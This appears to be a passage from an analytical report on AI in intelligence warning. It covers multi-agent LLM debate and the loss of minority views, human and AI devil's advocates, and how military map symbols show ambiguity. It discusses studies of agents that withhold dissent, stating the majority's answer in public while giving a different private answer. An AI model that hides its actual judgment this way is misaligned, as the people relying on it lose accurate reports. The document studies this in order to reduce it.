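An agency could measure how often its own models fail together on old questions with known outcomes, but it would need many questions to show that the rate is low. Chen found no co-failures among 130 multiple-choice science questions, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed that this problem can't be overcome for software that must almost never fail, because nobody can run enough tests to justify assuming independent failures. Surprise attacks are rare, so an agency may have only a few dozen past cases to test on,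 and the models' training data probably includes how most of them ended.

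## What happens to minority views when AI agents confer

When several models answer a question separately, an analyst can see where they disagree. Many systems then let the models, or several copies of one model, read each other's answers and answer again, a procedure called multi-agent debate. In the border case, suppose that four agents answer that the force is there for an exercise, while a fifth gives more weight to the blood supplies and predicts an attack. After two rounds of discussion, all five may answer "exercise". An analyst who sees only the final vote can't tell whether the four found a flaw in the fifth agent's argument or the fifth just switched to match the majority.

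### How a debate runs

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each agent answers the question separately and gives its reasons.
2. Each agent receives the other agents' latest answers and reasons.
3. Each agent writes a new answer, taking into account what it has read and its own previous answer. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.
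4. The software adopts the majority's final answer.

Early studies reported that debate improved agents' arithmetic, strategic reasoning and truthfulness. Researchers hoped that agents would challenge faulty reasoning and point out details that others had missed. Wynn and colleagues got mixed results when they tried debate with three older models. On common-sense questions, all ten teams did worse after debate than they would have by simply voting on their first answers. But in school mathematics, a team of one GPT-4o-mini and two small Llama models improved from 88.4% to 92.8%.

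A vote on separate answers is the right comparison, because voting often beats a single agent without any discussion. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, attribute most of the gains from debate to the vote. In their theory, if $p_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s belief in the correct answer after round $t$, then

$$E[\,p_{i,t+1}\mid p_{i,1},\dots,p_{i,t}\,]=p_{i,t}.$$

An agent that assigns 60% probability to the correct answer may move to 80% or 40% in the next round of debate, but on average it stays at 60%. Such a process is a martingale. The result assumes that each agent's belief matches the average belief of the agents it reads, so no agent has a systematic advantage in finding the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this result with other researchers' proof that debate can beat voting under different conditions.

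The two theories are compatible if, in some cases, criticism moves agents towards the truth more often than away from it. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) analyses such a case. Accuracy rises at first, but each round adds less than the one before. Meanwhile, the agents' answers become more alike, which leaves less variety in the final vote. This would explain why accuracy often peaks early and then falls.

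Debate can help a great deal on some tasks. Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, gave teams of agents logic puzzles about who is lying. On puzzles with four characters, the share of fully correct solutions rose from 17% to 69%. But discussion may not account for the whole gain, because none of the six comparisons had agents reconsider alone, and GPT-5 could settle ties. Agents that started in a wrong majority ended up right in only 3.6% to 34.4% of cases, depending on the model.

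In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of ten copies of a small model either debate or revise their answers alone, using the same instructions. With the Qwen model, the vote was right on 58.8% of difficult arithmetic problems after debate and 61.0% after solo revision. Debate had a larger effect on minority answers. On difficult knowledge questions, at least one Llama agent had the right answer 89% of the time after solo revision but only 69% of the time after debate. The accuracy of the teams' votes differed by less than three percentage points, so comparing final accuracy alone would barely have shown the loss.

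### Twenty-five agents, alone and together

On questions with a right answer, it is hard to tell how much variety a discussion should lose, because agents are supposed to converge on the truth. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, therefore chose contested political questions, such as whether to raise immigration. They gave 25 agents personas, such as a nurse or a shop owner, with starting views balanced between the two sides. The agents discussed each question for ten rounds. A separate model placed each reply on a scale from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly for), and the researchers computed the variance,

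$$\sigma_t^2=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{i=1}^{25}(x_i^t-\bar x^t)^2,$$

where $x_i^t$ is agent $i$'s position in round $t$ and $\bar x^t$ is the average. The variance is 0 if all the agents agree and close to 1 if they split evenly between the two extremes.

Agents may drift towards their model's favoured view even without reading each other's replies. To measure this drift, the researchers paired every group discussion with a solo run. The same agents started from the same first replies, but each then read only its own previous reply. Any variety the group lost beyond what the solo run lost therefore came from reading other agents' replies.

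| What each agent reads | Variance in round 1 | Variance in round 10 | Average loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own replies | 0.573 | 0.324 | 44% |
| All 24 other agents | 0.573 | 0.075 | 86% |
| About seven others, mostly in its own block | 0.573 | 0.097 | 82% |
| About six others, mostly neighbours on a ring | 0.573 | 0.165 | 70% |

Groups of agents ended less varied than the same agents working alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. Discussion does not account for all of the loss, because agents lost 44% of their variety even when working alone. Part of that solo loss may come from the instructions, which told agents only in the first round to match the strength of their wording to their view.

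The groups also didn't settle on compromises. In 53 of the 108 discussions, every agent that still held a view ended on the same side. The average distance from neutral rose from 0.70 to 0.78 in groups but fell to 0.60 in solo runs.

All three models in the experiment had only seven to eight billion parameters. Larger models may behave differently, but not necessarily more independently. In a small trial by Bertalanič and Fortuna, agreement after debate was 96.5% with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 83.5% with the 7-billion version.

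### Correct majorities lost and wrong ones repaired

Losing a minority view is often an improvement, since many minority views are wrong. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of the same model debate multiple-choice exam questions, with each of 14 models. In 6,925 debates, 253 correct majorities became wrong ones. Always keeping the initial majority answer would have prevented 251 of these losses, but also 804 corrections of wrong majorities.

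If every answer counts equally, these debates were worth having. Keeping the first majority answer would be better only if overturning a correct majority did more than about 3.2 times as much harm as failing to correct a wrong one. That is possible in intelligence work, where a debate that changes a correct warning of attack to "exercise" could do far more harm than one that leaves a false alarm uncorrected.

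Overall accuracy can hide how often debate overturns correct majorities. In one set of 200 debates, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, but six correct majorities became wrong and five wrong ones became right. How often a model changes its answers is also a poor measure of risk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Llama model revised about equally often, but Llama lost 8.5% of its correct majorities and Sonnet lost 2.2%. In a test of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, Li and colleagues found that debate produced more correct answers than private revision, so the poor results for small models may not apply to newer ones.

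### Teams of different models

Bertalanič and Fortuna tested mixing models, which might protect minority views, in teams of five agents from each of two models. The mixed team did worse than the better same-model team in six of eight settings, but agents exchanged answers in only four of the eight and revised alone in the rest.

| Team and test | Mixed team, debate | Mixed team, solo revision | Better same-model team, debate | Better same-model team, solo revision |
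|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, arithmetic | 33.7% | 35.0% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Qwen and Llama, knowledge | 48.3% | 51.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama and Ministral, arithmetic | 62.0% | 50.0% | 39.3% | 48.3% |
| Llama and Ministral, knowledge | 48.0% | 54.5% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

Most of the shortfall seems to come from adding a weaker model. In the mixed teams, debate lowered scores by one to seven points in three cases and raised them by twelve in the fourth. Each mixed team ran each test only once, on 100 questions, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

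When mixed teams gain from debate, the stronger member may supply most of the gain. Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* that, across five settings, the majority was never more accurate than the most influential member at its best. Other members had correct answers that the influential member lacked, but the team didn't use them. Giving the influential member an adversarial role removed the gain. A commander who receives the agreed view of three different models may therefore be getting one model's opinion.

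Some differences between models remain after debate. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), final-round agreement was 0.77 to 0.80 between agents from the same family and 0.68 to 0.72 between agents from different families. But this variety may be more useful without debate. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) found that pooling votes from several small models often beat the best of them by ten points or more on knowledge questions, and that skipping debate used less compute and was slightly more accurate.

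### Dissent that agents withhold

The fifth agent in the border case might answer "exercise" in the discussion but still answer "attack" if asked in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, looked for this gap by asking each agent for two answers in every round, one for the group and one that no other agent would see. They split the clues among the agents, so a team had to pool them to find the answer. Their tasks therefore resemble intelligence fusion more than an ordinary exam does.

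Their mathematical model has three main quantities. The withholding rate $c$ is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The internalisation rate $a$ is how often such an agent also adopts that answer in private. The correction rate $\gamma$ measures how much open disagreement moves agents towards the truth, after subtracting moves away from it. If almost everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents that are privately right by

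$$\Lambda = 1-ca+(1-c)\gamma .$$

A correct minority grows only if $\Lambda$ is above 1, which means that withholding has to stay below a critical rate:

$$c<c^*=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma+a}.$$

With $\gamma=0.6$ and $a=0.5$, the critical rate is about 55%. It drops to 40% if agents adopt the majority's answer more readily ($a=0.9$).

In tests with nine models, teams gained less from discussion as the rate of withheld dissent rose relative to the critical rate, although the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding and increased the gain, while forcing them to withhold dissent almost eliminated the gain. In a test of four models, preventing withholding helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three, including the recent Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private.

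Reasoning models voiced dissent more often, but they also adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence that supported their own answers. Switching reasoning off increased the gain from discussion. In the border case, an agent that favours "exercise" could argue its view openly and never mention the blood supplies.

An agent that adopts the majority's answer may still retain something of its original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity as they stated a majority's wrong answer and found traces of the fact their original answer depended on, though this doesn't show that the models still believed that fact. The traces largely vanished when a coordinator ordered every agent to state a particular answer, so reading internal activity would be an unreliable way to recover lost dissent.

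### Why exam results may not carry over

An intelligence question has a right answer, as exam questions do, but nobody can check it in time. This matters because the correction rate $\gamma$ is positive only if agents that reconsider reach the right answer more than half the time. If an opponent has planted most of the evidence, reconsidering may lead agents away from the truth. In that case $\gamma$ is negative, and a correct minority can't grow even if every agent speaks openly.

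Exam scores also count only the team's top answer. If the chance of an attack is 15%, a team that always answers "no attack" will be right 85% of the time, and a benchmark would reward it for leaving the attack out. Most exams supply the answer options too, so they don't test whether discussion would suppress a hypothesis that only one agent had thought of.

The political questions that Fadel and colleagues used also differ from intelligence questions in how far evidence can settle them. People can disagree about immigration because they have different values, and more evidence may not lead them to agree. Agents at a headquarters should sometimes converge, for example when a new satellite image rules out one explanation, so a loss of variety in their views could be a sign of learning.

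*Preserving Disagreement* (2026) argues that convergence is a failure in policy debates, where the aim is to map where different values lead. Using a different model for each perspective greatly reduced artificial consensus in both scenarios tested. Three designs based on the Delphi method, which BARD's users also followed, gave negative results with small models. Convergence in an intelligence debate is perhaps also a failure until evidence distinguishes between the hypotheses.

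### Sealed judgments and controlled exchange

The easiest protection is to have each agent record its answer, reasons and probabilities before it reads anyone else's, and to have the software prevent later changes to that record. In the border case, the commander could then see that the agents began split four to one, even if they all ended with "exercise". Fadel and colleagues recommend collecting judgments before agents interact, because 62% to 69% of the groups' total loss of variety had occurred by round two, when agents first read each other's replies. They also advise treating later rounds as arguments, not as further votes.

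Debate experiments routinely collect each model's own answer before the debate, so researchers have compared voting on those answers with voting after debate, mostly on exam questions. None of the studies above tested whether people make better decisions when they can see the sealed record. Sealing also can't remove errors that the models already share before they confer.

Limiting who reads whom has had less success. Bertalanič and Fortuna varied how many other agents each agent could read. On arithmetic problems, agents adopted the group's most common answer 69% of the time after reading two others and 73% after reading nine. They were never more accurate than agents that revised their answers alone. In *Group Perspective Matters* (2026), Wu, Song and colleagues trained software to choose which agents each one should read, and they report better accuracy at lower cost on mathematics and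 question answering. But training the software requires knowing whether the final answer was correct, which a headquarters may not find out for months, if ever.

Another approach changes how arguments reach the agents. Fadel and colleagues tried three remedies, and the most successful one removes names, merges near-duplicates and shuffles the arguments on each side. It also repeats recent arguments from a side that has nearly disappeared. Each agent then answers twice, reading a different side first each time, and changes its position only if both answers move in the same direction. An agent that hasn't moved for two rounds receives an argument against its view.

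This remedy left 5 of 108 discussions entirely on one side, compared with 53 without it. Of the other two remedies, one had agents write a private reply before a public one, and the other had them reason from their persona's own concerns. The three remedies each kept more variety than an ordinary discussion in 65 to 84 of 108 runs, but mostly delayed the halving of variety by about one round. A delay that short is useful only if the discussion ends soon afterwards, so it makes sense to limit the number of rounds too. The tests don't show which part of each remedy helped, or whether agents kept their views for good reasons or just became less responsive.

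### Reporting the minority view

Protecting a minority view during the discussion achieves little if the final report omits it. Suppose three agents give these probabilities:

| | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Agent 2 | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Agent 3 | 35% | 30% | 35% |
| Average | 60% | 25% | 15% |

If two agents put the chance of an attack at 5% and a third puts it at 35%, the average is 15%, the same as if all three had estimated 15%. Reporting the range, from 5% to 35%, shows that one agent read the evidence quite differently, and an analyst can then look at why.

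Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, tested a system that passes on several answers when the agents' probabilities leave real doubt. It averages the probabilities and reports every answer above a cutoff, which is set from past questions so that the list includes the correct answer at least 95% of the time. If only one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a person. In the border case, a 10% cutoff would keep all three hypotheses, while a 20% cutoff would omit the attack hypothesis.

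On exam questions where the agents first disagreed, 23.9% of debates ended with all of them agreeing on a wrong answer. The system still listed more than one answer in 81.9% of all 586 debates that ended in a wrong consensus. Simple thresholds on the top probability caught about as many of these cases, but gave only a warning, with no list of alternatives.

The 95% guarantee requires past and future questions to be of the same kind, which an opponent can prevent by changing tactics. It also requires at least 19 past cases, because with fewer the formula can guarantee 95% only by listing every possible answer. Even with enough cases, the list leaves out the arguments for each answer, which a minority report would include.

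A language model could write the missing argument, but it might do so poorly. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two public questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. Attaching the dissenting agent's sealed first answer word for word, with links to the reports it used, would be safer. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that agents lost important facts as they converged, and proposes shared evidence ledgers and explicit tracking of caveats as future work.

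Some systems go further and let the minority overturn the vote. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had three models from different companies debate 1,754 exam questions. The final vote split two to one on 686 of them, and the minority was right in 175 (25.5%) of those splits. They trained a small statistical program to recognise these cases from features of the debate, such as how much support each side received and whether the minority held its position. The program overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly. GPT-4o, used as a judge, overturned 164 and was wrong about 94, so it did worse than leaving the votes alone.

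The program raised overall accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. Even that figure may be too high, because the researchers chose the program's thresholds using the same questions they used to measure the gain. The program also learned from hundreds of splits with known answers, far more than an agency is likely to have for surprise attacks. A headquarters can also leave the vote as it is and still prepare for the minority's answer, which the exam didn't allow. Many commanders would hold back a reserve because of an explanation with a one-in-four chance of being right, even though few would adopt it.

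## AI devil's advocates in human groups

Discussion can silence people as well as AI agents. In the border case, a junior analyst who thinks the blood supplies point to an attack may keep quiet if three senior colleagues have already agreed on an exercise. One old remedy is a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. The Catholic Church created the post in the late sixteenth century to argue against the canonization of proposed saints. AI systems can now fill this role, and some of their supporters think they would do it better than people because they don't risk a promotion by disagreeing.

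### Israel's devil's-advocate office

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, whose military intelligence had judged war unlikely. Military intelligence then set up a small office to challenge its own assessments. The office is known as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

The devil's advocate office has been right at least twice without changing the outcome. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, a missile hit an Israeli naval vessel and killed four people. The ship's anti-missile system was off because naval intelligence denied that Hezbollah had such missiles. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devils Advocacy and Cyber Security*, the devil's advocate had argued that existing reports showed Hezbollah had them.

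In September 2023 the head of the IDF's devil's advocate unit challenged the belief that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, relaying a television report, says he sent papers to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September and made the same argument at two meetings. He expected Hamas to start a confrontation soon, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations. Hamas attacked on 7 October. This account relies on a letter the officer wrote two months later, and "a confrontation" is much less specific than the attack that took place. Still, he had given the right people the unwelcome hypothesis and his reasons in writing. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later* says that senior officials ignored both papers.

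INSS's *Intelligence Supervision* (2024) reviews a history of the office by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, who had access to internal documents. They found that the office was more effective when the chief of military intelligence trusted its head. They would judge the office by whether it makes analysts compete over how to interpret evidence, not by how often its own assessments prove correct. That standard is fair for a critic meant to raise unlikely explanations, but it makes failure hard to recognise. The history also isn't detached, since the intelligence chief wrote its introduction and gave its authors a prize.

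The official inquiry into the 1973 failure called for more than an internal critic. It recommended a new analysis unit in the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service) and a stronger research unit in the foreign ministry (Roll, 2025, *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*). Most of the inquiry's recommendations had no lasting effect, and military intelligence kept its leading role. The devil's advocate therefore worked inside the organisation it was supposed to challenge. Separate agencies with their own sources would have come closer to being independent channels.

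### The CIA's Red Cell

The 1973 war also surprised American intelligence. Marchio (2023), in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War of October 1973*, describes how the director of central intelligence, William Colby, asked his staff for a regular way to challenge the consensus. They tried using a devil's advocate three times. One general suggested adding an "artificial" dissent, clearly labelled, to estimates that had passed unanimously year after year.

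Many managers disliked the idea. Some said the role would push a person towards ever more extreme positions, because everyone would know it was an act. One asked what policymakers should do with a contrary view that the agencies had no grounds to accept. According to the staff study, managers were most willing to accept the options least likely to have any real effect. The final proposal, in February 1975, was to appoint an advocate only for papers that were unusually important, controversial or dangerous if wrong. Marchio found no record that Colby acted on it.

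Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet ordered the creation of the Red Cell, a small group that would write memos to provoke thought, without claiming to be authoritative. According to an account quoted on the blog Isegoria, the group included junior and senior analysts, a CIA case officer and an NSA analyst. Its members wrote three-page papers with titles such as "The View from Usama's Cave". Some senior analysts resented having nonexperts question their work.

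Evidence of the Red Cell's influence is thin. Marchio calls it a success but doesn't describe a decision it changed. The teaching guide to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team* lists the Red Cell's alternative analyses before the raid on Osama bin Laden as a success. But the Red Cell was a year old when the October 2002 estimate wrongly declared that Iraq had biological weapons. In 2005 the WMD Commission was still calling for contrarian groups "licensed to be troublesome". It added that these groups shouldn't always argue for the more alarming view, which is what a team of outside experts had done in 1976 when it reviewed estimates of the Soviet Union.

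### Assigned and authentic dissent

Assigned dissent seems better than none. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions when a devil's advocate criticised an expert's recommendation than when they received the recommendation alone. Results were less clear for dialectical inquiry, in which someone builds a complete rival plan on opposite assumptions. Psychologists have also tested whether an assigned critic works as well as someone who really disagrees.

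Authentic dissent seems to work even better than a devil's advocate. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a person who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter prompted more and better solutions than any of the three. In a companion experiment, an assigned advocate seemed to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed. One plausible reason is that people don't have to wonder why an intelligent colleague disagrees if the colleague is only playing a part.

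*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) examined what groups choose to read. It placed 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all the members had privately preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's-advocate procedure. Groups tend to ask for information that supports the option they already favour, and real disagreement reduced this bias more than the procedure did. Groups' confidence in their choice helped to explain the difference. This is perhaps the most useful of the three results for an intelligence staff, because a team that favours the exercise hypothesis has to decide whether to ask for more evidence on the blood supplies.

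There is also a statistical reason to give sincere dissent more weight. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the senior analysts are wrong about the exercise. A colleague who speaks up only when convinced would object 60% of the time if they are wrong and 15% of the time if they are right. After an objection, the odds that they are wrong become

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.6}{0.15}=1,$$

so the chance that they are wrong rises from 20% to 50%. An assigned advocate objects whether they are right or wrong. The second fraction is then 1/1, and the chance stays at 20%. The advocate can still change minds by pointing to a fact that others missed, but the mere existence of the objection tells the group nothing.

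### Building an AI advocate

In a headquarters, an AI devil's advocate could challenge either the AI system's fused assessment or the opinion of the staff. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested both kinds of target in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, an early randomised experiment in which groups made decisions with advice from an AI model. A second AI challenged either that advice or the group's majority view, and in some versions people could reply to it. The results suggested that challenging the AI's advice could help groups follow good advice and reject bad advice. People rated the interactive versions as more collaborative and of higher quality. The models of the time were much weaker than current ones, but the choice of target still matters, because a staff may have no majority view until the AI supplies one.

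Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, describe a complete system, which used GPT-4o in a group chat:

1. One component reads the discussion and summarises the majority opinion. It is separate because language models often lose track of material in the middle of a long conversation.
2. Another component writes the objection. It first acknowledges the majority's point of view, then raises a gentle counterargument, preferably as a question.
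3. A checker compares the draft with earlier messages, so that the AI doesn't keep making the same point.
4. The system posts after every eight messages, which gives each of four people time to state an opinion and answer somebody else's.

The checker turns each message into a list of numbers, a vector that represents its meaning, and computes the cosine similarity of two vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}.$$

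The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Messages on the same subject can score high even if they make different points, so a strict limit might block a new argument about the blood supplies because an earlier message mentioned them.

Choosing which view the AI should oppose can be difficult. According to the history of the Israeli office, analysts' arguments are often too vague to attack, or mix several claims together. An AI that has to summarise such a discussion may object to a view that nobody holds. Seniors in the experiment also noticed that the AI changed its position as the group's consensus changed, which made it less credible. These changes are almost unavoidable because the AI is designed to oppose whatever the majority currently thinks, whereas a sincere dissenter usually sticks to one view.

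A timer is also a crude way to decide when the AI should speak. Lee and colleagues suggest that it step in when a group agrees very quickly, repeats itself without new evidence or is about to decide. In the border case, the AI could ask just before the briefing, "What would we expect to see this week if this were an attack?"

### Three seniors and a junior

Lee and colleagues tested the system on 96 people in 24 groups of four. Each group had three seniors and one junior, chosen at random. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The groups had 20 minutes to decide whom to promote or which contractor to hire. Juniors believed that the seniors would decide whether they got a bonus, so disagreeing seemed to put it at risk.

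Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors didn't know about the private channel, and because the AI was already raising objections, they couldn't tell which ones came from the junior. The table gives the juniors' averages, with ratings from 1 to 7.

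| | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments plus relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The AI's own counterarguments made juniors more satisfied, and some said the atmosphere became more open. One junior felt less alone because the AI was disagreeing too. Having the AI relay messages for juniors was meant to protect them more, but it made them less satisfied. It also made them feel less safe, and this effect was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They typed more text but didn't send more messages, and the increase in text was not significant after the correction.

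Interviews suggest why the relay backfired. Seniors often ignored the AI, and one said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors lost nothing when this happened to the AI's own argument, but when it happened to a relayed message, the junior watched the group ignore a view that was secretly theirs and had no way to claim or defend it. Juniors also had to follow two conversations at once and wait up to eight messages for the AI to post.

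*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported that AI counterarguments raised satisfaction in 12 groups. This is probably not independent confirmation, because those groups almost certainly make up half of the later study. The juniors' safety score with the AI is 4.08 in both papers, with the same standard deviation of 2.15. The earlier paper puts the same juniors' score without AI at 3.67, so their sense of safety rose slightly with the AI, though not significantly. The small fall in the table comes from including the other groups in the "No AI" column.

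Neither paper shows that AI dissent led to better decisions. The tasks had no correct answer, and about 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors preferred. Only 12 juniors used each version of the system, all the participants were Korean, and the seniority was made up for the experiment. An officer who contradicts a real general risks much more than a small bonus, which might make an anonymous channel more valuable but also make being ignored feel worse.

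### The "Chief Skeptic"

Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell of the US Army's Command and General Staff College want to give an AI advocate a much larger role. In Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), they propose a "Chief Skeptic" for national-security leaders and military planners. It would run an analysis of competing hypotheses, replace vague phrases such as "we feel strongly" with numerical probabilities, ask for missing data, and play out scenarios in which the plan fails. They describe no prototype and report no test.

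They base their case on disasters they think such a system would have prevented. On Iraq, they argue it would have made policymakers consider whether Saddam Hussein was bluffing about his weapons. That might have helped, but the matrix has little experimental support, and analysts who explained away the warnings about Curveball could have explained away a rival hypothesis too.

They argue that the system would have required a probability of catastrophic failure before the space shuttle Challenger launched, and that a stark number would have made the launch nearly indefensible. But NASA already had numbers. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the official inquiry, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. A system that asked only the managers would have received a precise and very reassuring answer.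 Asking both groups and displaying the gap would have been more useful.

The proposal also leaves open which side must prove its case. The Chief Skeptic would have asked Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, for clinical trial results and rejected its claims if it provided none. Demanding proof in this way works well against false alarms such as the one over Iraq. In 1973 and 2023, Israel made the opposite mistake and dismissed a real threat. If the Chief Skeptic asks for proof that an attack is coming, it will side with the analysts who expect an exercise, because one agent's report about blood is hardly proof. To avoid this bias, it would have to question reassuring judgments as hard as alarming ones.

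### A critic with no career to lose

The best argument for an AI advocate is that people often know about a problem but are afraid to mention it. Roberts, in *The Devil's Advocate*, imagines an AI that automatically critiques every major proposal. In her example, a team hears a plan on Monday, receives a twelve-page critique on Tuesday, and meets again on Wednesday with marked-up copies. A technical lead who had private doubts can then say, "Section 3.2 about integration dependencies—we need to address this." Roberts reports that people find criticism easier to accept from a machine with no motives of its own. She gives no data, and her firm is developing the tool.

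The seniors who ignored GPT-4o had the opposite reaction. Both accounts could be right, since reading a long critique alone is different from seeing a chatbot interrupt a 20-minute discussion. A headquarters could get some of the benefit by giving people time to read the objection and requiring a short reply. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest having every member respond to the AI's point before the group votes. But a required reply can easily become a formality.

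Fear for one's career also explains only part of the problem. The head of the Israeli office spoke up four times in one week, as his job required, but no superior would act on what he said. An AI could have written the same two papers without needing courage, but the same officials could still have ignored them.

Objections are even easier to ignore when they are routine. Suppose an AI challenges all 500 assessments that a headquarters produces in a year, and 10 of those assessments are wrong. Even if every challenge is well argued, 490 will oppose a correct assessment, and busy staff will soon learn to skim the challenges. The 1975 proposal to reserve the advocate for the most consequential papers would reduce this problem. The AI could also rate how serious each objection is, but the ratings would be informative only if highly rated objections had often proved justified, which is hard to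 check for surprise attacks.

An AI advocate may also share the weaknesses of the system it criticises. Richard Shryock, who led the American review of the 1973 failure, argued that a challenger is valuable mainly for bringing a different perspective and shouldn't share the analysts' preconceptions. A model told to argue against its own assessment doesn't gain a different perspective, and a model from another developer may share many of the same blind spots. Either model is unlikely to question the vehicle count if it reads only the fused picture.

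The most serious risk is that the AI's dissent replaces human dissent. A commander can cite the AI's critique as proof that the staff considered other views, and an analyst with doubts can decide that the AI has already covered them. Having an official dissenter doesn't guarantee that others can dissent. Ynet's *Israeli intelligence reservists allege IDF stuck in pre-October 7 mindset* reports that dozens of reservists complained after the October 2023 attack that the military was silencing dissenting views, even though Israel had kept a devil's advocate office for fifty years. The Cipher Brief recommends training every analyst to question assumptions instead of depending on a few designated contrarians. The office's historians argue, however, that there will be no culture of criticism without an institution for it.

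An AI could support a human dissenter instead of replacing one. One junior in the experiment said they would keep using the AI to supplement their own voice, but not to replace it. In the border case, the junior analyst could write down the attack hypothesis first, then have the AI search for evidence on both sides and point out weak steps in the argument. The analyst would sign the result, so the commander would know that somebody believed it. Nobody has tested this arrangement in an intelligence staff. An agency that tried it could count the signed dissents its analysts submit before and after it introduces the AI, and a fall in that number would be a reason to withdraw the AI.

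## Showing ambiguity in the common operational picture

An analyst's signed dissent still has to reach the commander, who usually looks at the common operational picture. This is a map shared across the headquarters, on which each symbol stands for a unit, vehicle, aircraft or event. The commander can read it in seconds, but only because everything the staff know and doubt about a contact has to fit into one small symbol.

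### How a probability becomes one symbol

Fusion software usually holds more information about a contact than the symbol shows. *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* explains a method that combines evidence from several sensors into a degree of belief about a target's identity. It can assign belief to a group of possibilities when the evidence doesn't separate them. Suppose it assigns 0.5 to "hostile", 0.2 to "neutral" and 0.3 to "one or the other" for an aircraft. Belief in "hostile" is then 0.5, and could rise to 0.8 if later evidence moved the undecided 0.3 to "hostile".

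To draw a symbol, the software or an operator has to turn these numbers into one identity. The simplest rule picks the most probable one, so a contact that is 51% likely to be hostile looks the same as one that is 99% likely. A more careful rule also considers the cost of mistakes, and labels a contact hostile if

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the contact is hostile, $C_f$ is the cost of a false alarm and $C_m$ is the cost of missing a real threat. If a miss is nine times as costly, the hostile symbol appears at anything above 10%. That may be sensible, but an officer who doesn't know the rule can't work back from the symbol to the probability. In the border case, picking the most probable explanation turns 60% exercise, 25% bluff and 15% attack into "exercise force".

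### What the symbol standards can express

The main American standard for military symbols is the US Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022), better known as MIL-STD-2525E. NATO's equivalent, APP-6, is closely related, and an older edition, *APP-6A*, derives from an early version of the American standard. The US Army's field manual *Military Symbols* implements both standards for land operations. In this system, a symbol's border, called the frame, shows whose side the object is on, whether it is on land, at sea, in the air or in space, and whether it is actually there.

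The standards do have words for doubt. The 2014 edition of MIL-STD-2525, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff posted online, defines several identities between friend and enemy:

- "Pending" is for a track that has not yet gone through identification.
- "Assumed friend" is for a track that is probably friendly, judging by its characteristics, behaviour or origin.
- "Suspect" is for a track that is potentially hostile on the same kinds of grounds.
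- "Hostile" is for a track whose characteristics, behaviour or origin indicate a threat, although the label doesn't by itself give permission to fire.

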